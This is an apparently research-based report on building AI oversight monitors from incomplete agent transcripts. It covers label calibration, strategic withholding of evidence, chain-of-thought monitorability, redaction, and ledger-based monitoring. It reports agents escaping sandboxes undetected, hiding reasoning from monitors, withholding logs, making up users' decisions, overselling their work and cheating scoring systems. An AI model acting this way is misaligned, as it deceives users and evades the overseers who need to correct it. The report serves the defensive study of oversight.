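To compare these labels, imagine 10,000 sessions that a faulty logger cuts off halfway, at random. The agent went on to do harm in 100 of them. The first half usually contains only ordinary work on the slow web service, but sometimes the agent also reads the firewall's configuration, which has little to do with speed. Suppose this sign appears in 30 of the 100 bad sessions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A session with the sign has a 30 in 129 chance of being bad, or 23%. A session without it has a 70 in 9,871 chance, or 0.7%.

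A model trained on these sessions with full-run labels learns exactly those two figures. But developers rarely have such data. They usually have about equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, and they cut some short to imitate faults. The table gives the scores a flexible model would learn from different choices of training data.

| Label on the cut-off sessions | Score without the early sign | Score with the early sign |
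|---|---|---|
| Full run, realistic proportions | 0.7% | 23% |
| Full run, equal numbers of bad and harmless sessions | 41% | 97% |
| Full run, only bad sessions cut off | about 100% | about 100% |
| Visible text, so always "harmless" | 0% | 0% |
| "Cannot tell" | no score | no score |

With equal numbers, a routine job that happens to be cut off scores 41%, although nothing in the remaining text justifies that score. Cutting off only the bad sessions is worse, because the cutoff then predicts the label perfectly.

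The label "harmless" has the opposite fault, though it seems better justified because a person reading the same text would find nothing wrong with it. The model learns that a session that breaks off is safe, when the session only lacks proof of harm. It also learns to ignore the early sign, because 30 bad sessions that contain the sign are now labeled harmless. A small probe applies the same few weights to every input, so it may then give the sign less weight in complete transcripts too.

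The label "cannot tell" avoids both errors, but it treats 0.7% and 23% the same. It is also easy to overuse. A developer who applies it to every incomplete transcript trains the model to detect incompleteness. If the session breaks off after the command that deletes the firewall rule, the label should be "bad", because the transcript already contains the evidence, no matter how much else is missing.

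### When the full-run label is right

The full-run label is right when the developer treats the output as a probability. A score of 0.7% then means that about seven in a thousand sessions with this record went on to do harm, not that this particular agent has done something wrong. No monitor that reads only the first half of the run can give a better estimate.

As before, the developer must cut off bad and harmless sessions equally often and at similar points, and either use realistic proportions of each or correct for the proportions afterwards. Elkan's adjustment for the base rate lowers the 41% to 0.7% and the 97% to 23%. Correcting afterwards is usually better because realistic proportions waste data. At a 1% base rate, only about two of 200 cut-off sessions would be bad.

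The developer must also test whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Almost every session in the group that scores 0.7% is harmless, so a model that always answers "harmless" would do best on a check that counts right and wrong verdicts. It is better to collect many sessions with similar scores and compare their average score with the share that turned out to be harmful.

Full-run labels are especially useful for training a monitor that watches an agent live. Such a monitor sees only the beginning of the run and is meant to stop harm before it happens, so it needs to learn which beginnings tend to lead to harm.

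These labels exist only where somebody knows how the run ended. A developer who removes parts of complete transcripts always knows the ending. But when a record really is missing, as with the Anthropic agent that deleted computing jobs outside the logging system, it may be impossible to establish what happened. Leaving such cases out of training does no harm if they resemble the others, but it is misleading if the worst runs are the most likely to lack a record.

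### When to decline to judge

If a monitor can answer "cannot tell", training needs to penalise that answer. If training penalises only wrong verdicts, the monitor does best by answering "cannot tell" every time.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best policy for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a refusal, the system should refuse whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − d. For example, if the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so refusing is never the better choice once d exceeds 0.5.

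For a monitor, the two errors have different costs. Suppose it can let a run pass, stop the agent automatically, or refer the case to a person who finds out the truth. As before, p is the probability that the run is bad, a miss costs M and a false alarm, which here means stopping a harmless run, costs F. If a referral costs R, it is the cheapest choice when

R/M < p < 1 − R/F.

With R = 1, F = 20 and M = 300, the monitor should pass runs below 0.33%, stop those above 95% and refer the rest. It should therefore refer all the cut-off sessions, including those without the early sign, which are at 0.7%.

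The rule depends on correct probabilities. In the earlier calculation with marked gaps, a complete log without a warning sign had a 0.10% chance of being bad. A monitor trained only on complete logs would give a cut-off session roughly the same score, because it would find no warning sign there either. The session would pass, although under the rule it should be referred. A badly calibrated monitor with a refusal option may therefore refuse the wrong cases.

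### The burden of referred cases

Referring all 10,000 cut-off sessions would mean a loss of 10,000 units. Passing the ones without the early sign would mean a loss of 21,000, because they contain 70 attacks. But the value of reviewers' time isn't fixed. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 runs a week in April 2026, and at that rate 10,000 sessions would take almost four years.

When reviewers are this scarce, each referral displaces another, so the effective penalty R rises. At R = 5, the lower limit becomes 1.7%, so the sessions without the early sign now pass and only the 129 with it go to a person. Those 129 contain 30 of the 100 attacks, whereas 129 sessions picked at random would contain about one. The full-run label is worth the effort here, because a monitor that answers "cannot tell" for every incomplete log gives the reviewers 10,000 cases in no particular order.

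Chow's rule also assumes that a referral settles the matter. A person who reads the same cut-off log can't tell what happened next either. The referral helps only if the reviewer can find more evidence, for example by checking the firewall's current rules or asking the user. Suppose this works in a share s of cases and the rest pass. Referring a run then beats passing it only when

p > R/(sM).

With R = 1 and M = 300, the limit is 0.33% if reviewers always find the answer and 3.3% if they find it one time in ten. At a limit of 3.3%, sessions without the early sign are not worth a reviewer's time.

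Missing evidence was a problem in clinics that used Google's eye-screening system, which checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics in Thailand. Before it arrived, nurses assessed each photograph themselves and sent it to an eye doctor for review. The system rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, often because the clinic's lighting made it hard to take a good one. The patient might then have to travel to see a specialist, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

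Refusing to grade a dark photograph is sensible for each patient, but across a national screening program it can create a large number of referrals. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes, about 200 retinal specialists and a goal of screening 60% of those patients every year. If one in five screened patients had an unreadable photograph, there would be 540,000 extra referrals a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. That is about 11 every working day, in addition to the patients whose disease the system had found.

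*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later trial in Thailand's national programme, in which 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral for eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. Specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the trial did not test what happens when people look only at the cases a system declines.

Training on clinic photographs might have reduced refusals of dim images that still showed enough of the retina, but it could not have helped with images that lacked the necessary detail. A photograph can also be blurred by a cataract, which clouds the lens of the eye and itself needs treatment, so a doctor may learn something about the patient from an unreadable image.

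### When silence is a bad sign

Nobody in a clinic gains from a blurred photograph, but in other settings the party under review decides what to reveal, so a sceptical reader can draw inferences from what is missing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, make the classic argument.

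Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, in equal numbers, and each can show a certificate that proves the quality. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If nobody shows a certificate, they pay the average, which is 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 can get more by showing theirs. The silent sellers now have an average quality of 2, so those with quality 3 show their certificates too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the sellers with quality 2 follow. Only sellers with quality 1 stay silent, so buyers are right to treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

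Applied to oversight, this would mean assuming the worst about any missing record. But the argument has demanding conditions:

- The reader knows that the other party has the evidence and could show it.
- Whoever shows the evidence can withhold parts of it but can't forge it.
- Showing it costs nothing.
- The reader knows which way the other party wants the decision to go.
- The other party expects the reader to be sceptical.

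Accidental loss violates the first condition, because an agent can't produce a log that a network error destroyed. Privacy violates the third. The Anthropic employees who opt out of monitoring because they handle users' data have a good reason to withhold records, so the missing records don't imply wrongdoing.

The second condition is doubtful whenever an agent writes part of the record. A command log from separate software is stronger evidence of what happened in a session than the agent's own account, which is only a claim. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, argues that developers should treat everything a possibly hostile agent produces as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record it as security-critical infrastructure. Rein adds that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at concealment, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence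 in reasoning and logs.

Relaxing the first condition changes the result gradually. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a market where buyers can't be sure that the seller has any information to disclose. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and half the sellers have no certificate. The price for silent sellers is then 0.41. Sellers with certificates for quality above 0.41 show them, while those with certificates for lower quality stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who have no certificate. If 90% of sellers have certificates, the price for silent sellers falls to 0.24. Hiding bad evidence therefore works better when honest parties lack evidence more often.

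### Why "flag every gap" fails

The same effect determines whether a monitor can treat every cut-off transcript as suspicious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and accidents cut off the transcripts of some share of the harmless runs. The table covers two cases. In the first, someone withholds part of the transcript of every bad run. In the second, someone does this for only one bad run in ten, and accidents cut off the transcripts of the other nine at the same rate as those of harmless runs.

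| Accidental loss | Harmless runs flagged | Share of cut-off runs that are bad, if all bad runs withhold | The same share, if one in ten withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 4.8% | 1.4% |

If records are never lost by accident, a gap proves that the agent withheld evidence, and flagging every gap raises no false alarms. If 20% of records are lost by accident, the same policy raises 1,980 false alarms in 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. Even if every bad agent withheld evidence, more than 95% of the flagged runs would be harmless. If only one in ten did, a run with a gap would be barely more likely to be bad than the average run (1%), and the policy would miss 72 of the 100 bad runs because their records would arrive complete.

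A developer can't choose between the last two columns by studying old transcripts. If no agent has withheld evidence so far, every gap in those transcripts is accidental, and a monitor trained on matched data learns to treat gaps as accidental. The guarantee that marked gaps can be handled at any loss rate also doesn't apply here, because it covers only losses that are random or depend on visible data.

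### Scores that don't reward withholding

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) looks for classifiers that remain accurate when some people hide information and others don't have it. In one example, a college asks applicants for an SAT or ACT score. An applicant who reports one score may have taken only one test, or may have taken both and withheld the worse result. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject all incomplete applications, and everyone would report both scores.

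Suppose each score is high or low. The college wants to accept applicants who report only a high ACT score and reject those with a high ACT and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the second group would leave out their SAT scores. In the paper's example, the policy with the fewest errors rejects both groups. This turns away some good applicants who took only the ACT, and no amount of training data would prevent that.

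Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier f truthful if hiding information never improves the result. When x′ is a version of x with some parts removed, and 1 means acceptance,

f(x) ≥ f(x′).

For a monitor, this rule means that removing evidence must never lower the suspicion score. Applied strictly to cut-off sessions, the rule produces a great many false alarms. Almost any ordinary beginning could belong to an attack, so a monitor that flags the complete attack must also flag every session that stops after such a beginning. This is the policy in the table above.

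The rule rejects fewer honest agents when there are several independent ways to clear a run. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a set of simpler ones, each of which requires certain pieces of information and rejects anyone who lacks them. An applicant gets in if any of them accepts. Withholding information can therefore make an applicant fail a simpler classifier but never helps it pass one. For the firewall, one classifier might require a complete command log showing no change to the rules, and another might require trustworthy copies of the rules from before and after the session. An honest agent whose command log disappears can then still pass the second.

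The paper's "hill-climbing" method trains such a set, with each classifier learning from the cases that the others reject. The researchers tested it on credit applications from four countries, with four pieces of information per applicant and 20% of the values removed at random. They compared it with two ordinary ways to handle gaps: training a separate model for each combination of available information, and filling each gap with a typical value. In the strategic test, applicants knew the classifier and hid information whenever doing so improved their chances. Random guessing scores 50%.

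| Country | Method | Accuracy, nobody hides | Accuracy, applicants hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Separate models | 80.8% | 54.5% |
| | Typical values | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| | Hill-climbing | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Germany | Separate models | 63.1% | 50.8% |
| | Typical values | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| | Hill-climbing | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Poland | Separate models | 67.0% | 51.1% |
| | Typical values | 71.4% | 66.0% |
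| | Hill-climbing | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | Separate models | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| | Typical values | 67.0% | 61.8% |
| | Hill-climbing | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Using a separate model for each kind of gap is close to matched training, since each model learns from records with the same gaps as those it will judge. On the Australian data, the separate models were the most accurate method when everyone reported honestly, but they were little better than guessing once applicants began to hide things, because applicants could choose which model judged them by choosing what to leave out.

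Filling gaps with typical values held up well on the Australian and Polish data because those values happened to count against applicants, so hiding information didn't help them. That won't always be the case. When the method used all the available information instead of four items, its accuracy on the Polish data fell from 72.9% to 50.7%.

Protecting against hidden evidence reduced accuracy when nobody hid anything. In Poland, hill-climbing was 5.5 points less accurate than the typical-value method under those conditions, and only equally accurate in the strategic test. The case for a truthful monitor therefore depends on whether anyone is likely to withhold evidence. It also depends on the paper's assumptions that applicants can hide facts but not invent them, and that the training data predate any hiding. Adversarial training, as used with reward models, is another way to prepare for such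 behaviour, but it covers only the tactics that the search finds.

A simpler method from the same paper may suit probes and other small classifiers. It is a logistic regression in which no value or weight can be negative and a missing item counts as zero, so information can only help an applicant. A monitor built this way would give credit for evidence of good conduct, such as a complete log with no unrequested deletions, and no credit for a missing log. Using all the information in the Polish data, sorted into categories first, this method reached 77.3% whether or not applicants hid anything.

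### Reasoning that becomes unreadable or disappears

An agent's written reasoning is the part of the record most likely to be missing even when logging works correctly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why today's reasoning may be readable only because of how developers currently train models. Much of the training rewards correct results regardless of how the model reaches them, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English. Under some proposed designs, models would reason in internal numbers and might write none of it down.

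*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that some models already produce reasoning that is hard to read. Of the 14 models studied, three (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read.

Much of the R1 result came from how one hosting company ran the model. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the test on R1 through a different hosting company, with 100 science questions and three answers to each. GPT-4o again scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less readable text, and the average fell from 4.3 to 2.3. None of the new samples scored 7 or more, compared with 20% of the original ones. R1 also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% compared with 36.6%, which suggests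 that the first company was running a damaged version of the model. Jose accepted the criticism and agreed that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims.

A monitor trained on the first set of transcripts could have learned that garbled reasoning is normal for R1, and one trained to be suspicious of garbled reasoning would have raised alarms about a hosting fault. A developer needs to know what causes unreadable text before deciding how a monitor should treat it. Running the same model on other equipment is an easy way to find out.

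Reasoning can also stay readable but leave out what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training which rewards or penalises the reasoning itself might make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them. After training with a penalty on its reasoning, it still takes 100 but mentions only 40. Anyone counting the mentioned shortcuts would think the model was behaving much better, while the same monitor, if it relied on the model's account, would miss 60 shortcuts instead of 20.

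Missing reasoning will probably become more common even without such penalties. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard reasoning is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

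*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. It reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

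In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, without its usual safeguards, escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

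These trends change how much a monitor can infer from missing reasoning. Suppose 1% of runs are bad, and an older agent gives no useful reasoning in 10% of harmless runs and 30% of bad ones. A run without useful reasoning then has a 2.9% chance of being bad. If a newer agent gives none in 60% of harmless runs and 70% of bad ones, the chance is only 1.2%. A monitor trained on the older agent would overstate the risk for more than half of the newer agent's runs. The monitor's developer needs examples from the newer agent, with labels based on what the agent did.

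The developer should also train and test the monitor on copies of transcripts with the reasoning removed, keeping the labels from the full runs. The difference in catch rates shows how much detection depends on the reasoning. This difference was large for GPT-5 in METR's tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and the institute doesn't expect other evidence to make up for its absence soon.

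A reward model needs more care than a monitor when evidence is missing. If a monitor gives suspicious reasoning a higher score, a person looks at the run, but if a reward model subtracts points for the same reasoning, the agent may learn to write something else and behave as before. Subtracting points for giving no reasoning is no safer, because it rewards the agent for writing reasoning that looks reassuring, whether or not it is true. A developer can avoid both pressures by letting the monitor, but not the reward model, read the reasoning. Some pressure may remain because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out, people who see an agent's reasoning when they rate its answers can pass their preferences on to the reward model.

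## What does realistic training data cost, and can the inputs be repaired instead?

Realistic training data takes a lot of work to collect, mainly because misbehaviour is rare and people have to read long transcripts to find it. For one fairly common kind of misbehaviour, a single reviewer would need about two years to find 100 cases. Repairing the inputs often takes less work, and better logging can preserve evidence that training could never recover. But repairs that shorten a transcript can remove the most important evidence, and every model that reads the shorter version will then miss it.

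### What removing personal data deletes

Real transcripts contain private messages, code and passwords, so few outsiders can use them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used about 3,000 coding transcripts donated by four research fellows. For one experiment, it excluded every transcript over 70,000 tokens so the rest would fit in the judging model's context window.

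A developer can remove personal data from transcripts before sharing them, but common methods may delete the evidence of a fault and still reveal the person. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 240 runs of automated data-processing tasks with invented customers. They planted a fault in 210 of the runs. In one, a request for customer A's 64 records returned 16 of customer B's. A diagnostic program read a redacted record of each run and proposed a repair, which the researchers applied before checking the output.

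| What the program received | Correct output after repair (of 210) | Customer singled out (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 210 | 65 |
| Identifiers replaced by placeholders | 140 | 225 |
| Identity fields deleted | 140 | 221 |
| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

With placeholders, the program couldn't distinguish customer A from customer B, so it detected none of the 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's data. An encoded copy of A's email address also remained in a notification. The original record exposed the requested customer in every run, but it often exposed other customers too, which made it harder to single out the right one.

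Pseudonyms are only a partial solution. Xu and colleagues wrote their pseudonym program for the same identifier formats they used in the test, so it would probably miss some identifiers in real data. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever method the researchers used.

The damage from redaction depends on which details the judgement needs. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a program that links separate sessions belonging to the same attack. For one agent framework, redacting the prompts cut the program's AUROC from 0.704 to 0.581, while deleting half the tool events at random left it at 0.701. On a larger dataset, deleting events did more harm than redacting prompts. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), removing names, emails and phone numbers hardly affected a program that works out which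 agent wrote which text.

Cleaning can also remove the transcripts most useful for training oversight models. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared real work transcripts for training agents. They replaced sensitive identifiers with consistent substitutes but discarded harmful tasks, runs with unresolved privacy risks and runs with too many errors. They then removed formatting noise and clarified the users' instructions. These choices are sensible for training an agent, but a monitor trained on the result would learn from clean transcripts with very little misbehaviour.

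### Expert time and disagreement

Labelling one run can take 20 minutes to two hours. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) reviewed errors a model had already flagged, which took about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved more code. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) examined every step. A software run took 40 minutes to annotate, and repeated checks brought the total to about two hours.

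Annotators agree more about whether something went wrong than about where. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studied written solutions rather than agent runs, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Longer runs and more code make it harder to agree on the step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement on the critical step with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.67 on another with longer runs and more code. Labels for whole runs are therefore cheaper and more consistent than the step-by-step labels a developer would need to train a model to find the critical step.

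Missing evidence also causes disagreements between reviewers. When two reviewers labelled the same 32 runs for *CUA-SWE* (2026), many of their disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown".

A language model can draft the labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, which would have been too expensive to label by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the evidence and settled every label. Their agreement on failed runs, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, though starting from the same draft may have raised it.

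### How many transcripts does it take to find 100 cases?

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that measuring a monitor's catch rate takes about 100 confirmed cases. If the true rate is 85%, 100 cases give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Let π be the share of runs that contain the misbehaviour and s the share of those cases that reviewers recognise. The expected number of runs they must read to find 100 cases is

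N = 100 / (πs).

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. A model judged that 1.8% of them contained severe "overselling", in which the agent misleads the user about its work. In one example, a faulty tool returned empty answers to all sixteen of the agent's questions, so the agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

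With π = 0.018 and reviewers who recognise every case, the number of sessions needed to find 100 cases, N, is about 5,600 on average. Mohl and colleagues assumed for planning purposes that people recognise 80% of cases, which raises N to about 6,900. At 30 minutes per session, that is about 3,500 hours of reading, or two years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. Because the number of cases varies by chance, a developer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least 100 needs about 8,100 sessions.

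| Runs with the misbehaviour | Runs to review | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,250 | 625 |
| 1.8% | 6,944 | 3,472 |
| 0.1% | 125,000 | 62,500 |
| 0.01% | 1,250,000 | 625,000 |

A hundred cases may also represent far fewer distinct situations. When Transluce looked for agents that weakened a review process without permission, one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and reports that a session was more likely to contain misalignment if the previous session in the same code repository did (52% compared with 34%).

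An existing monitor can reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it flags 80% of bad sessions and 5% of harmless ones, and people read only what it flags. Getting 100 confirmed cases of overselling then requires screening about 8,700 sessions, of which people read about 550. The monitor misses another 31 bad sessions. These are the most useful examples for training a new monitor, but a random sample of 500 cleared sessions would contain only about two of them.

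*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that a model that learns what is safe from transcripts a monitor has cleared may reproduce that monitor's decisions instead of correcting its errors. Mohl and colleagues had people review both flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weighted the results to represent the full set. Even so, they struggled to find 100 confirmed cases.

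### Misbehaviour labelled as harmless

If reviewers read 6,944 sessions and recognise 100 of the 125 bad ones, they label the other 25 harmless. A better monitor that flags all 25 will appear to raise 25 false alarms. That adds 0.37 percentage points to its measured false alarm rate, which is a lot for a developer who can tolerate a rate of only 1%.

The effect on training depends on which cases the reviewers miss. If s(x) is the chance that they recognise misbehaviour in transcript x, and they never label a harmless run as bad, a flexible model learns

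P(labelled bad | x) = s(x) · P(bad | x).

If s(x), the chance that reviewers recognise a case, is 0.8 for every transcript, all the scores are 20% too low. The ranking is still correct, and dividing by 0.8 corrects the scores. But suppose reviewers recognise 95% of obvious cases and 20% of subtle ones. If an obvious transcript and a subtle one both deserve a score of 50%, the obvious one will get 47.5% and the subtle one 10%. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the model is learning to underrate the subtle cases that reviewers miss.

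Omissions are one likely blind spot. Transluce found it hard to detect when an agent had failed to mention something, because the judge had to check the entire transcript. Transluce also told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence and to treat anything unknown as not severe. This avoids false accusations, but a monitor trained on the resulting labels would learn to rate unclear cases as not severe.

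### Data that ages

Labels become less useful as agents change. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that the rate of misalignment per user turn fell by about 0.00026 a day between February 2025 and April 2026, or almost 0.1 over a year. Elkan's base-rate adjustment can correct the oversight model's scores if only the frequency of misbehaviour changes, but the developer needs new examples if the misbehaviour itself looks different.

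New formats can cause errors even when the behaviour stays the same. Mohl and colleagues developed their prompts on transcripts without conversations between an agent and a user. On a customer-service benchmark that contains such conversations, GPT-5.4 mistook the format for a leak of information that the agent shouldn't have had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't make this mistake with the same prompts.

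### Better records

Only better logging can capture evidence that would otherwise go unrecorded. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found attempts to cheat the scoring system in 314. The ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score, so the researchers needed additional logging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes another common gap. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. But logging everything would expose workers' and users' private data to people who don't need it.

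For the firewall session, a developer could keep the user's request, the command, and the firewall rules from before and after the command ran. These records take far less space than the full session and would settle most disputes about what the agent did.

A developer who has to remove text should mark where it was. The earlier calculations showed that this lets a model handle random gaps, however frequent they are. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the marks should also preserve relationships, for example by using "customer 1" and "customer 2" instead of "removed" twice. Another option is to compare the names before deleting them and record only the result, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer". In a separate test of 42 faults, a second, independently written program repaired all of them with pseudonyms and 39 with recorded comparisons. In two of the three failures, the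 record lacked a setting that the program needed.

Converting logs to a single format can spare a monitor from learning several. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) converts six formats into one nested list of steps. Two models that labelled the converted runs agreed 91% of the time, but without a comparison with unconverted runs, it's unclear how much the conversion helped.

Splitting a long run makes each piece easier to read if each one includes the user's instructions. If a developer splits a 500,000-token session into ten pieces and repeats a 2,000-token request in each, the total token count grows by only 3.6%. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per session, the rate per piece must be about 0.1% if the errors are independent. An oversight model that reads each piece separately can't detect that three payments in different pieces together exceed a limit, unless it also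 receives the running total.

### When less information works better

Giving a monitor the whole record doesn't always improve its judgement. In 2026, researchers compared four monitors on runs in which an agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an ordinary task and sometimes a harmful side task. The three environments covered office assistance, machine-learning engineering and short programming problems. One monitor read only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning, and a third read both. In the fourth, an extractor model read everything and copied out suspicious excerpts, then an evaluator model scored the run from those excerpts and a description of the main task.

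The extract-and-evaluate monitor did best in seven of the eight combinations of monitoring model and environment. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitoring the office tasks, where the monitor that read everything did best. The monitor that read only actions, without the reasoning, was never the best and was the worst in five of the eight.

On the programming problems, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor and a 1% false alarm rate, extraction raised the catch rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. The gain rose to 31.5 points when the stronger GPT-4.1 made the final judgement. Using GPT-4.1 for this step added little to the cost because the evaluator reads only short excerpts.

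The researchers' explanation is that agents often discussed the side task openly, and the monitor treated it as the user's request, even though the user's real instructions were also in its input. The evaluator received fewer of these justifications. In the office tasks, however, the extractor often classified the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages. The main results come from transcripts of roughly 1,000 to 40,000 tokens, so they don't show how well extraction works on runs of half a million tokens.

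### Ledgers that several checks can share

An extractor normally has to know what to look for. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries written without that knowledge. A writer model reads a run once and produces a ledger, a factual account of each action with its recipient, amount or file, and no verdict. A reader model later receives the ledger and one rule, such as "do not email anyone the user didn't mention", but not the transcript, and scores how suspicious the run is.

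The researchers used 900 runs from three benchmarks, and programs determined the correct verdicts from the tool logs. The writer and reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model. The table compares AUROC for Gemma 4 12B reading ledgers, the same model reading full transcripts, and a 31-billion-parameter model reading full transcripts. "Reworded" rules omit tool names, and "combined" rules depend on several facts.

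| Runs and rules | 12B, ledger | 12B, full | 31B, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench, combined | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
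| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 | – |

With the 12B model, ledgers were significantly better than full transcripts on four of the eight sets of rules, with no clear difference on the other four. Adding the full action log to the ledger lowered AUROC by 0.086 on the combined SHADE-Arena rules, which is more evidence that irrelevant material can harm a monitor.

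Checking a SHADE-Arena run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 when the model reread the transcript for each rule. For a single rule, the ledger took slightly more tokens (34,000 compared with 30,000), so it saved tokens from the second check onwards. This saving assumes that rules arrive one at a time. With ten rules in one request, reading the transcript was about as accurate as using the ledger and took about as many tokens. Asking the 12B model to list the relevant actions before judging a transcript also removed any clear difference in accuracy, but the model still had to read the full transcript for every rule.

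Ledgers did badly on computer use, where much of the evidence is in long file contents and command outputs. They also did worse than full transcripts, by 0.127, on rules about what a message said. In τ²-bench, where users can also operate tools, many ledgers didn't record whether the user or the agent had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

### What an extractor can lose

An extractor or summariser is also an oversight model with imperfect inputs. It has to find the decisive line in the same long transcript, and the final judge can't recover what the extractor or summariser leaves out. If the first stage keeps the decisive evidence in a share e of bad runs, and the judge catches a share j of those, the two stages together catch about ej of bad runs. With e = 0.8 and j = 0.95, that is about 76%, so a single monitor that catches 80% at the same false alarm rate would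 be better.

Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions and found that the ledger recorded 71% of them with the recipient, amount or file. If omissions were independent, a ledger would keep all three suspicious payments with their amounts only 36% of the time. Ledgers with fixed headings did worse, at 30%. One reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

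The method of shortening logs matters as much as their length. When the researchers cut each log to about 1,240 tokens by keeping only the earliest tool calls, AUROC was 0.503, no better than guessing. When they instead shortened every result equally, AUROC was 0.804.

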